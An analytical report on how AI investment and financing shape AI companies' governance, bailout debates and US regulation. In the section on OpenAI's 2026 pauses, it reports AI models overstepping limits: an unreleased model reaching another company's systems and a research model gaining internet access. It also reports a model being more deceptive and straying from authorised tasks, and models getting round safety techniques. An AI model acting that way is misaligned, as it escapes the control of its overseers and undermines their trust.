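OpenAI's commitments are much larger relative to its income. In late 2025, The Blaze recounts, the investor Brad Gerstner asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how a company with $13 billion in revenue could afford $1.4 trillion in commitments. Altman replied by offering to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. The commitments ran over about eight years, so OpenAI would owe an average of $175 billion a year, more than thirteen times that revenue. The total included both firm contracts and looser agreements. Anthropic's deals at the time were smaller, such as its November 2025 agreement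 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion, which the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The shares rose 17 per cent that day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, so the base offering was only about 5 per cent of the company. Fortune reported that the price fell below $83 within a week but was about 45 per cent above the offer price by 4 December.

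Other sources give larger totals. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports an estimate from the research firm TrendForce that covers Oracle and four Chinese companies as well as the original four. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports two Bank of England estimates, one of what the hyperscalers will borrow this year and one of everything they owe or have promised. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cites industry forecasts for the following five years.

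| Amount | What it counts | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| $515 billion | Capital spending by four hyperscalers, January to September 2026 | Spent |
| $720–740 billion | Capital spending by the same four in all of 2026 | Mostly spent, the rest planned |
| $957 billion | Capital spending by nine companies in 2026 | Forecast |
| Over $305 billion | Hyperscalers' bond issues in 2026 | Mostly borrowed already |
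| Over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees | Owed or promised, some of it conditionally |
| $1.4 trillion | OpenAI's commitments in late 2025 | Partly contracted, partly announced |
| Over $5 trillion | AI infrastructure worldwide over five years | Forecast |

Adding these figures together would count some of the money several times. Suppose OpenAI promises to pay Oracle $10 billion for computing, and Oracle borrows $6 billion and spends it on chips to provide that computing. Journalists could add up the contract, the loan and the purchase and report $22 billion of AI investment, even though all three concern the same chips.

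*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the $4 trillion is also not a forecast of losses. A guarantee costs money only if somebody defaults, and a company that signs a lease gets the use of a building in return. Totals for past spending also differ in scope. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) counts AI projects, while Fitzgerald's total of over $2 trillion covers all capital spending in the four companies' history.

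### How do companies pay for it?

The hyperscalers at first paid for their AI spending out of their own profits. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash they bring in minus capital spending) fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. In the latest quarter it was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

They have therefore turned to outside investors. Their bond issues will more than double in 2026 and make up about 8 per cent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. Riskier firms are borrowing too. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) records that AI companies had issued 41 per cent of new American high-yield bonds so far that year, excluding refinancing, although they made up only 1 per cent of an index of such bonds at the end of 2025. Alphabet also raised almost $85 billion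 in the second quarter by selling new shares.

Private credit funds lend directly to companies, without going through a bank or a public bond market. The same report cites an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that private credit's share of AI financing rose from 9 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025.

Many data centres belong to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own one project. As the AI Now Institute explains, this company's debt stays off the technology firm's balance sheet. Meta has a similar arrangement for two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are together expected to cost $41 billion. It will own 20 per cent of them, so it pays about $8 billion and other investors provide the other $33 billion. Meta will rent the sites, starting in 2028 and 2029. In such deals, the technology firm often supports the separate company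 with a long lease or a guarantee, so it may still have to pay if the project fails.

Companies can also borrow against their chips. Suppose a firm borrows $8 billion to help buy $10 billion of chips and repays the loan evenly over five years. After two years it still owes $4.8 billion. If a better chip has come out by then and the old ones would sell for only $4 billion, a lender who seizes them loses $800 million. Investors are already wary of CoreWeave, a firm that rents out AI chips. Faisal reports that some of its bonds, which are not backed by chips, recently traded at 74 cents on the dollar and yielded about 18 per cent.

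Finally, suppliers invest in their customers. When Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion. Microsoft's data centres run largely on Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's money may come back to it as sales. This is not improper, and a supplier may expect its customer to do well. But if demand for AI is lower than expected, the supplier's sales will fall and its investment will lose value at the same time.

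### Who would lose the money?

Shareholders would lose first, and they include many people who never chose to invest in AI. AI companies now make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. Someone with $100,000 of retirement savings in a fund that tracks the index therefore has about $50,000 in AI companies. That figure overstates the exposure to AI itself, because Microsoft and Amazon would still have large businesses without it.

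Lenders are the next group at risk. They include pension funds and insurers, which buy bonds and put money into private credit funds. AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* lists pensions and life insurance policies among the savings at risk. Their potential losses are hard to estimate, partly because off-balance-sheet deals make it harder to tell where the risk ends up, according to the July report. Loan sales also move the risk. According to Faisal, Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly been trying to sell portfolios of AI-related loans, which would protect the banks but pass the risk to buyers that regulators may watch less closely.

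Electricity customers could pay as well, if utilities build power stations and lines for data centres that then close or never open. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes an official Virginia study that found data centres were paying their full share under current rates. The study still projected that future demand would add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's generation and transmission costs.

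### Is a data centre like a reactor?

Collingridge blamed nuclear power's inflexibility on high capital cost, long lead times, large units and special infrastructure. AI also has a high capital cost, but the money buys assets with very different lifespans. About 65 per cent of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. The other 35 per cent went on data centres, which are expected to last between seven and forty years.

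A company can often build a data centre in one to three years, whereas a typical reactor in the late 1960s took almost six years to go from construction permit to operating licence. Investors in AI should therefore discover mistakes sooner, but they are also committing money faster. In December 2025 analysts expected five hyperscalers to spend less than $600 billion in 2028, and by the following summer they had raised their forecast to more than $1 trillion. Utilities made a similar mistake when they ordered dozens of large reactors before they knew how well the first ones worked.

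Unlike a nuclear reactor, which works only as a whole, a large data centre consists of thousands of similar machines. Its owner can open one hall before building the next, or switch off half the servers and keep using the others. A government could therefore limit how much computing a company uses for some purpose without closing the whole site.

The power supply is the part that most resembles a nuclear programme. Power stations and high-voltage lines last for decades, and a line can take longer to build than the data centre it serves. Data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and existing contracts could raise their share to 31 per cent by 2034, according to Marciniak. But other customers can use much of this infrastructure. In parts of west London, where data centres had taken up grid capacity, developers heard that some new housing might have to wait until 2037 for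 a connection. If those data centres closed, other customers would be eager to take over the grid capacity, though a power station built for a remote site might have no other buyers.

Despite the existing demand, the Irish regulator now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their maximum demand, and to add renewable supply. As with nuclear power and gene patents, the authorities are stricter with projects that nobody has built yet.

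The telecommunications boom of the 1990s gives some idea of what a crash in AI investment would leave behind. American telecoms companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion in 2002. Many failed, but their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground and later carried much of the internet's traffic. Marciniak warns against expecting the same of AI, because chips lose value quickly and may suit only certain software. After ten years, an AI chip may not be worth the electricity it uses, while an unused cable still works as well as it did when it was laid.

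Contracts vary more than physical assets do, and companies keep most contract terms private. Suppose a firm has ordered $10 billion of computing and can cancel for a fee of 20 per cent. A ban on its product would cost it $2 billion in fees, plus the lost profits, and its supplier would have to find another customer. Without a right to cancel, the firm would owe the full $10 billion, but the supplier could collect only what the firm was able to pay. Bondholders in Washington State faced this problem when they relied on utilities' contracts to pay for two cancelled reactors. OpenAI can meet its largest commitments only if its revenue keeps growing very quickly, so its suppliers share the risk that it won't.

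### What happens when the chips wear out

Nobody is sure how long AI chips will stay useful. Bank of England staff describe the evidence as mixed, because shortages have kept older chips in demand while rapid improvements could make them obsolete early. A company that owns $600 billion of chips must spend about $100 billion a year to maintain its stock if they last six years, or $200 billion if they last three. JP Morgan estimates that the industry may need more than $2 trillion for chips over the next five years.

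Spending on AI chips is easier to reverse because the chips have short lives. If a government told companies to stop using a certain kind of chip in six years, most of those in use today would have reached the end of their planned lives by then. The owners would lose future business but would have to retire little equipment early. A nuclear reactor's owner given the same six years' notice could lose thirty years of output.

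The short lives of AI chips also give investors leverage each time the chips need replacing, because an AI company must keep raising capital just to maintain its position. Short-lived chips therefore make lock-in through sunk costs less likely, but they make AI companies and the governments that favour them more dependent on investor sentiment.

Most borrowing for AI so far has paid for buildings, usually with loans that run for more than ten years. If a building cannot supply the power or cooling that newer chips need, its rent may fall long before the owner has repaid the loan. Part of the commitment can therefore last longer than the equipment it was made for.

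### How much does the economy depend on AI?

Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta has risen from just under 1 per cent of American output in 2024 to somewhat over 2 per cent in 2026. American output is a little over $30 trillion a year. The spending percentages are only a rough guide to AI's share of output, because they include warehouses and foreign data centres but leave out Oracle, SpaceX and many smaller builders.

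Data centre construction's effect on growth is less stable than its share of output. Suppose a country produces 100 in total, and data centre construction rises from 1 to 2 while everything else stays the same. Output grows by 1 per cent. If construction stays at 2 the next year, it adds nothing to growth. If it instead falls back to 1, output shrinks by about 1 per cent, even though companies are building as much as they did two years earlier. Imported chips make both the rise and the fall smaller, because their production counts towards another country's output. A government that relies on this growth could therefore be unhappy with a rule that only stopped the spending from rising.

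The stock market depends on AI far more heavily. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, which in turn makes up about half the value of the world's listed shares, so these companies account for about a quarter of the world total. In one week in November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, lost more than $4 trillion in value. Prices partly recovered, and there was no financial crisis.

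The Bank of England is more concerned about the connections between lenders. In the November edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it says AI investment is supporting global growth, but describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes trouble more likely to spread from one part of the financial system to another. It also thinks the demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. That would raise borrowing costs for people and governments with no stake in AI.

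In July the Bank had tested a severe case, in which disappointment about AI made American share prices fall 45 per cent over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs rise sharply. British output fell by 2.2 percentage points. That would be a serious recession, but British banks had already passed stress tests at least as harsh. This is reassuring about banks in one country with relatively few AI companies, but less so about private credit funds or a crash that comes after several more years of borrowing. In the scenario, the markets for American and British government bonds kept working well, and the Bank adds that the damage could have been greater if they had come under pressure.

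### Would a collapse force a rescue?

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested federal loan guarantees, Common Dreams reported. A guarantee makes borrowing cheaper because the government repays the lenders if the company can't. Altman then said that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that the country had at least five leading AI companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

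The case for public support is stronger for lenders than for AI companies. If many loans went bad together, emergency lending could cost the public less than the recession it prevented. A government might also want to keep a company running because its army or hospitals depended on the company's models, but it could do that without protecting the shareholders. A data centre in bankruptcy usually keeps its value as a working business, so a new owner can buy it cheaply and keep running it.

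Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, two Democrats in the House of Representatives, favour letting failing AI companies go bankrupt. Their resolution of 28 October 2026 opposes federal rescues both for AI companies and for financial institutions that fail because they invested in them, according to *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff made a similar demand on 19 November in a Wall Street Journal article, "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail" (2026). Four days later, *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that he would put a resolution to the Senate.

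Earlier in the year, Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, had argued in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* that AI has the hallmarks of a speculative bubble and urged officials to prepare to resist demands for help. *Brace for Impact*, a later report by the institute and Americans for Financial Reform, describes weaknesses in the financial system that could turn an AI crash into a wider crisis. Scherer goes further in a newspaper article, *The AI bubble could burst*, saying the harm could exceed that of the 2008 financial crisis.

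The Bank of England's scenario doesn't support a comparison with the 2008 financial crisis, at least for Britain. The largest borrowers also have high credit ratings and profitable older businesses, unlike many of the households that defaulted on their mortgages then. Scherer could fairly answer that official tests before 2008 were reassuring too, and that much of the new debt is hard to see.

Investors may doubt a promise not to rescue anyone, just as householders in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example would doubt a promise not to build levees. The House resolution is nonbinding, and a later Congress could override even a binding law with a new one. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, can also lend in an emergency without a vote in Congress. Since 2010 the law has barred it from designing an emergency lending programme for a single failing company, but it can still support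 a whole market, which would also benefit lenders to the AI industry.

The government's current support for the industry weakens the promise further. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists direct investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centres and help with foreign sales, and concludes that a bailout has already begun. That stretches the term, since the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and nothing has collapsed. But a government that owns shares in AI companies and has told voters that these companies are vital to the country will find it harder to let them fail.

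Voters, however, may discourage politicians from attempting a bailout. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence in government, argues that Democrats who do not fully oppose a bailout will share the blame for it. If politicians expect to lose office over a bailout, investors have more reason to believe a promise not to attempt one.

Bond prices suggest that investors do not expect the government to rescue every AI company. Few lenders would demand 18 per cent a year from CoreWeave if they thought taxpayers would repay them. Alphabet and Microsoft pay low rates, but this is not evidence that investors expect a rescue, because both companies look able to repay their debts without help. Expecting a rescue would be most dangerous among lenders who fund many AI projects at once. They would charge too little for the risk, companies would borrow more, and a regulator who later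 wanted a strict rule would have to consider its effect on more loans.

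## Does investment change how AI companies govern themselves?

AI companies make many decisions that no law yet covers, such as when a model is too dangerous to release or when to stop training one. OpenAI (2026) says in its Frontier Governance Framework that some of its internal safety practices go beyond what the law requires. A company can drop a voluntary practice faster than a government can repeal a law, so if investors influence AI governance, the effect should show up early inside companies. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected pressure from investors and set up unusual legal structures to resist it.

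### Structures meant to resist investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investment, controlled by the non-profit's board. The directors' duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its non-profit. If an investor put in $10 million and the stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would receive $2 billion. An investor close to the cap had little to gain from a risky release, but one far below it had the same reasons to want growth as any other shareholder.

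Anthropic focused on who chooses its directors. When it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it explained that shareholders normally elect directors, can remove them, and are the only people who can sue them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit but does not make them answer to the public. Anthropic therefore gave a special class of stock to a trust whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust would elect a growing share of the board, reaching a majority within four years.

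Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's structure faced its first serious test on 17 November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes his return to an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors, and notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left.

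The investors could not outvote OpenAI's board. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, instead offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. That sale would probably not have gone ahead if most of the staff had left.

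The board kept its legal powers throughout, but it would have been running a company with almost no employees. Microsoft could not easily recover what it had already spent. Its influence came instead from the computing power it had yet to supply and from employees who could leave, much as the oil companies in Canada had relied on rigs they could move across the border.

We don't know how many employees would have signed without the share sale. Some were loyal to Altman, and others thought the board had explained itself badly. The dispute may not have been about safety. Lawyers who reviewed the dismissal concluded that it was caused by a breakdown in trust, not by worries about product safety or the pace of development. Investors and employees with shares could evidently defeat the board, but it is unclear whether they would have fought as hard against a decision to delay a dangerous model.

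### What OpenAI gave up in 2025

OpenAI's later investors agreed to terms that tied their funding to a change in its structure. Investors in the October 2024 funding round could reportedly reclaim their money if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation control the business, while the non-profit would hold shares and do charitable work. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed in March 2025 to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

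OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it was based, because these officials protect charitable assets. After talks with both, it announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. SoftBank did not withdraw, and the restructuring took effect that October.

| | Before the restructuring | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
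| Who controls the company | The non-profit's board | The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap |
| The non-profit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | About 26 per cent of the shares, and more if their price rises very steeply |

The attorneys general added conditions on safety. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety or security questions. A Foundation committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

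The end of the caps is the clearest case of investors' money changing how an AI company governs itself, because OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion under its agreement with SoftBank if it didn't restructure. OpenAI may have wanted to remove the caps anyway, since ordinary shares make it easier to raise money and pay staff, but that reason also has to do with investment. The non-profit kept control because state law gave two officials a say in the restructuring. SoftBank accepted the revised plan, so OpenAI had been ready to give up more than SoftBank turned out to require.

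The Foundation's remaining control over OpenAI may be weaker than it looks. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so the directors mostly supervise themselves. Fried, a governance scholar quoted in the article, thinks they are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were. He expects nothing drastic soon but argues that a governance structure also has to work under less congenial successors. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, a change Fried considers less significant than it might appear.

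### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 brought in many new shareholders but gave them hardly any power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
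| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain matters only | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' single Class F share decides who fills the other three seats. In its filing, Anthropic warns ordinary shareholders that they generally can't affect the result of any vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Selling more stock does not dilute the founders' vote, which lapses only once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders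 as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders.

The trustees choose their own successors but do not run the company. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. It is less clear how the trust could be changed before the offering. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no provision in the earlier charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

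This structure guards against outside investors much better than against insiders who own shares. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. They may well put safety first, but they hold the most votes and also have a large financial stake in the company.

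Two of Anthropic's suppliers, Amazon and Google, owned 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company after the offering, but their shares carried no general voting rights. Suppliers can also influence Anthropic through their contracts, which set when it can draw on promised finance and what happens if it does not pay rent (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). AMD, for example, makes money available as Anthropic receives and installs its chips. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

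The contracts could make a long pause expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $71 billion of that is due in the year after September 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and a full year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, which would not cover even these payments.

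But Anthropic also has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz puts its holdings before the offering at $131 billion, and the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together these would cover three and a half times the coming year's computing bills. The money investors have already put in therefore makes a pause of several months easier to afford, but a pause of several years would be much harder because the contracts run for up to two decades and Anthropic would eventually need to raise more.

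Sharma (2026) asks in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Nobody outside the company has yet been able to observe whether it would.

### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, the company replaced it with regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and a roadmap of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding.

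Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also doubted that any company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It said it would still delay if it believed it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The critics point out that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes a gradual weakening of the policy, with each step taken at a higher valuation. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with looser descriptions, and SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

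The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic's valuation was rising so fast that almost any decision would have coincided with an increase. Investors had also put in $13 billion in September 2025, while the promise was still in force. It evidently did not deter them, though perhaps they never expected Anthropic to keep it.

Anthropic also accepted a commercial loss that February. It refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A company that sought only profit would probably have given way. But losing government customers is much less expensive than falling behind in training, so we can't infer from this dispute what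 Anthropic would do if a pause threatened its whole business.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns in its filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that the company also says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mowshowitz nonetheless thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In an amended version, Anthropic adds that it may "imminently" reach its own policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, so its revised rules may soon be tested.

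These warnings give the directors some freedom, because an investor who has read them can hardly complain of being surprised by a costly delay. According to the filing, directors must also balance shareholders' interests against other people's interests and the company's public purpose, but it doesn't specify which should take priority. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) calls this sort of language "wiggle room". OpenAI's directors have less wiggle room on paper, because the attorneys general told them not to consider shareholders' finances at all in safety decisions.

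Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, but members of the public cannot. Courts seldom second-guess directors who have considered the question honestly.

On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the abandoned promise to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster development, according to The Next Web, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

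Anthropic's natural defence is the argument it made in February, that if rivals are going to build such systems anyway, a careful company does more good by being among the leaders than by staying out. But every leading company can make this argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to improve itself, and that the company will not slow down unilaterally. The statement is a serious criticism of what Anthropic is doing, but it contains no evidence that investors are the cause.

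### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026, even though it had promised to spend far more than it earned. If large commitments prevented companies from slowing down, OpenAI should have been among the least able to do so.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause included its largest planned run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it paused because an unreleased model had reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and because an upcoming model, Astra, might have crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

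The second pause was broader. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said Astra had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported Astra was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

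OpenAI's September pause and its cancellation of a finished model are strong evidence that a heavily committed company can still stop for safety reasons. The cancellation is especially strong evidence because OpenAI had already paid to train the model and was about to start earning from it. The pause lasted only eleven days, however, and a successor to the cancelled model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Both delays were short, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI could stop for a year.

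OpenAI may also have had motives other than safety. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reports the August announcement alongside a threat of Senate action from Bernie Sanders. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, mentions resignations and public warnings from former researchers, and reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training might have freed some machines for paying customers, so it would have cost OpenAI less than it seemed.

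### Investors, rivals and changed views of risk

Investor pressure, competition and new evidence of danger should affect a company's behaviour differently. If investors were the main obstacle to a pause, the company should become more willing to pause once it has plenty of cash, whatever its rivals do. If competition were the obstacle, it should be willing to pause as long as its rivals do too. If new evidence had changed its view of risk, it should act soon after an incident or a bad test result, even when that is expensive.

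OpenAI's pauses fit the last explanation best, because each followed a specific incident. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for "extreme caution", and the company says it will support international rules on when development should slow or stop. Competition also matters to OpenAI. Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed a joint pause with rival companies, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) records OpenAI's view that a company holding back alone can fall behind.

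Going by Anthropic's own account, its change of policy looks more like a response to competition, but a company would naturally prefer that explanation to one about money. Competition and financial pressure are also hard to separate, because earlier spending commitments make it more dangerous to lose customers. Suppose a company would lose a fifth of its customers to a rival if it paused for six months. If it had no large bills, it could accept the loss and try to win them back. If it had already promised the revenue from those customers to its suppliers, it might need new investors just as its prospects worsened.

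Internal documents could distinguish between the causes better than public statements. For Anthropic, the most useful would be dated drafts of version 3.0 of the policy, the board's minutes, and any advice from the trustees. If executives began removing the promise after investors or lenders objected, the critics would have a strong case. Anthropic's explanation would look right if executives began after studying rivals' progress and the policy never came up in the financing talks. The trust agreement would show who can overrule the trustees, and with what majority.

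For OpenAI, the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra would show whether the model failed a standard set in advance. Forecasts of what each pause would cost, and any messages from investors at the time, would show how much money the company believed it was risking. The supply contracts matter for both companies because, if payments rise or financing disappears when a model is late, investors and suppliers can influence a safety decision without asking for anything.

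## Have governments held back from regulating AI because of the money invested?

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, even though American companies spend more on AI than companies anywhere else. Several states have passed such laws, and since 2025 the federal government has repeatedly tried to override them. The European Union has postponed part of its AI Act, and Britain still lacks the AI law its government promised in 2024. Investment may explain some of this hesitation. But governments have imposed new rules on AI companies since 2025, and American voters have turned against data centres.

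### The attempts to override state laws

States have written most of the binding American rules on AI, so the industry has a strong interest in preemption, where a federal law or order overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly lobbied for the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

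President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to win in court to overturn one.

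Later attempts came from the White House, from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and from two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan.

| Date | Attempt | What it would do to state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Clause in a budget bill | Stop states enforcing most AI laws for ten years | Rejected by the Senate |
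| December 2025 | Executive order | Challenge them in court and withhold some federal money | In force, but no court ruling yet |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A recommendation to Congress |
| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill | Override laws on the development of AI models for three years | Followed by a narrower bill |
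| July 2026 | FTC policy statement | Treat laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal rules | Proposed |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan | Bar new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Not yet passed |

The proposals in Congress have become narrower over time, and the later ones would also regulate the industry. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have overridden the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois but put similar duties into federal law. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

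The draft still met strong opposition. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs a group campaigning for AI regulation, said it would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. The draft also split the Democrats, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat undercut it.

On 19 November Trahan switched to supporting a federal floor, a minimum standard that states can exceed. If Congress required companies to report serious incidents within seven days, a floor would override California's fifteen-day limit but leave New York's stricter 72-hour limit in place. A ceiling would override both state limits.

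### What reasons did politicians give?

In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says that regulation must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", and in their summary, the sponsors warn of a patchwork of state rules. Neither Obernolte nor Trahan mentioned the money already invested.

In November 2025, Trump wrote on social media that investment in AI was making the American economy the "hottest" in the world, and that overregulation by the states threatened this growth. In his executive order the following month, he credited his policies with attracting trillions of dollars of investment. He also described a race with foreign adversaries, so investment was one of at least two reasons for the order.

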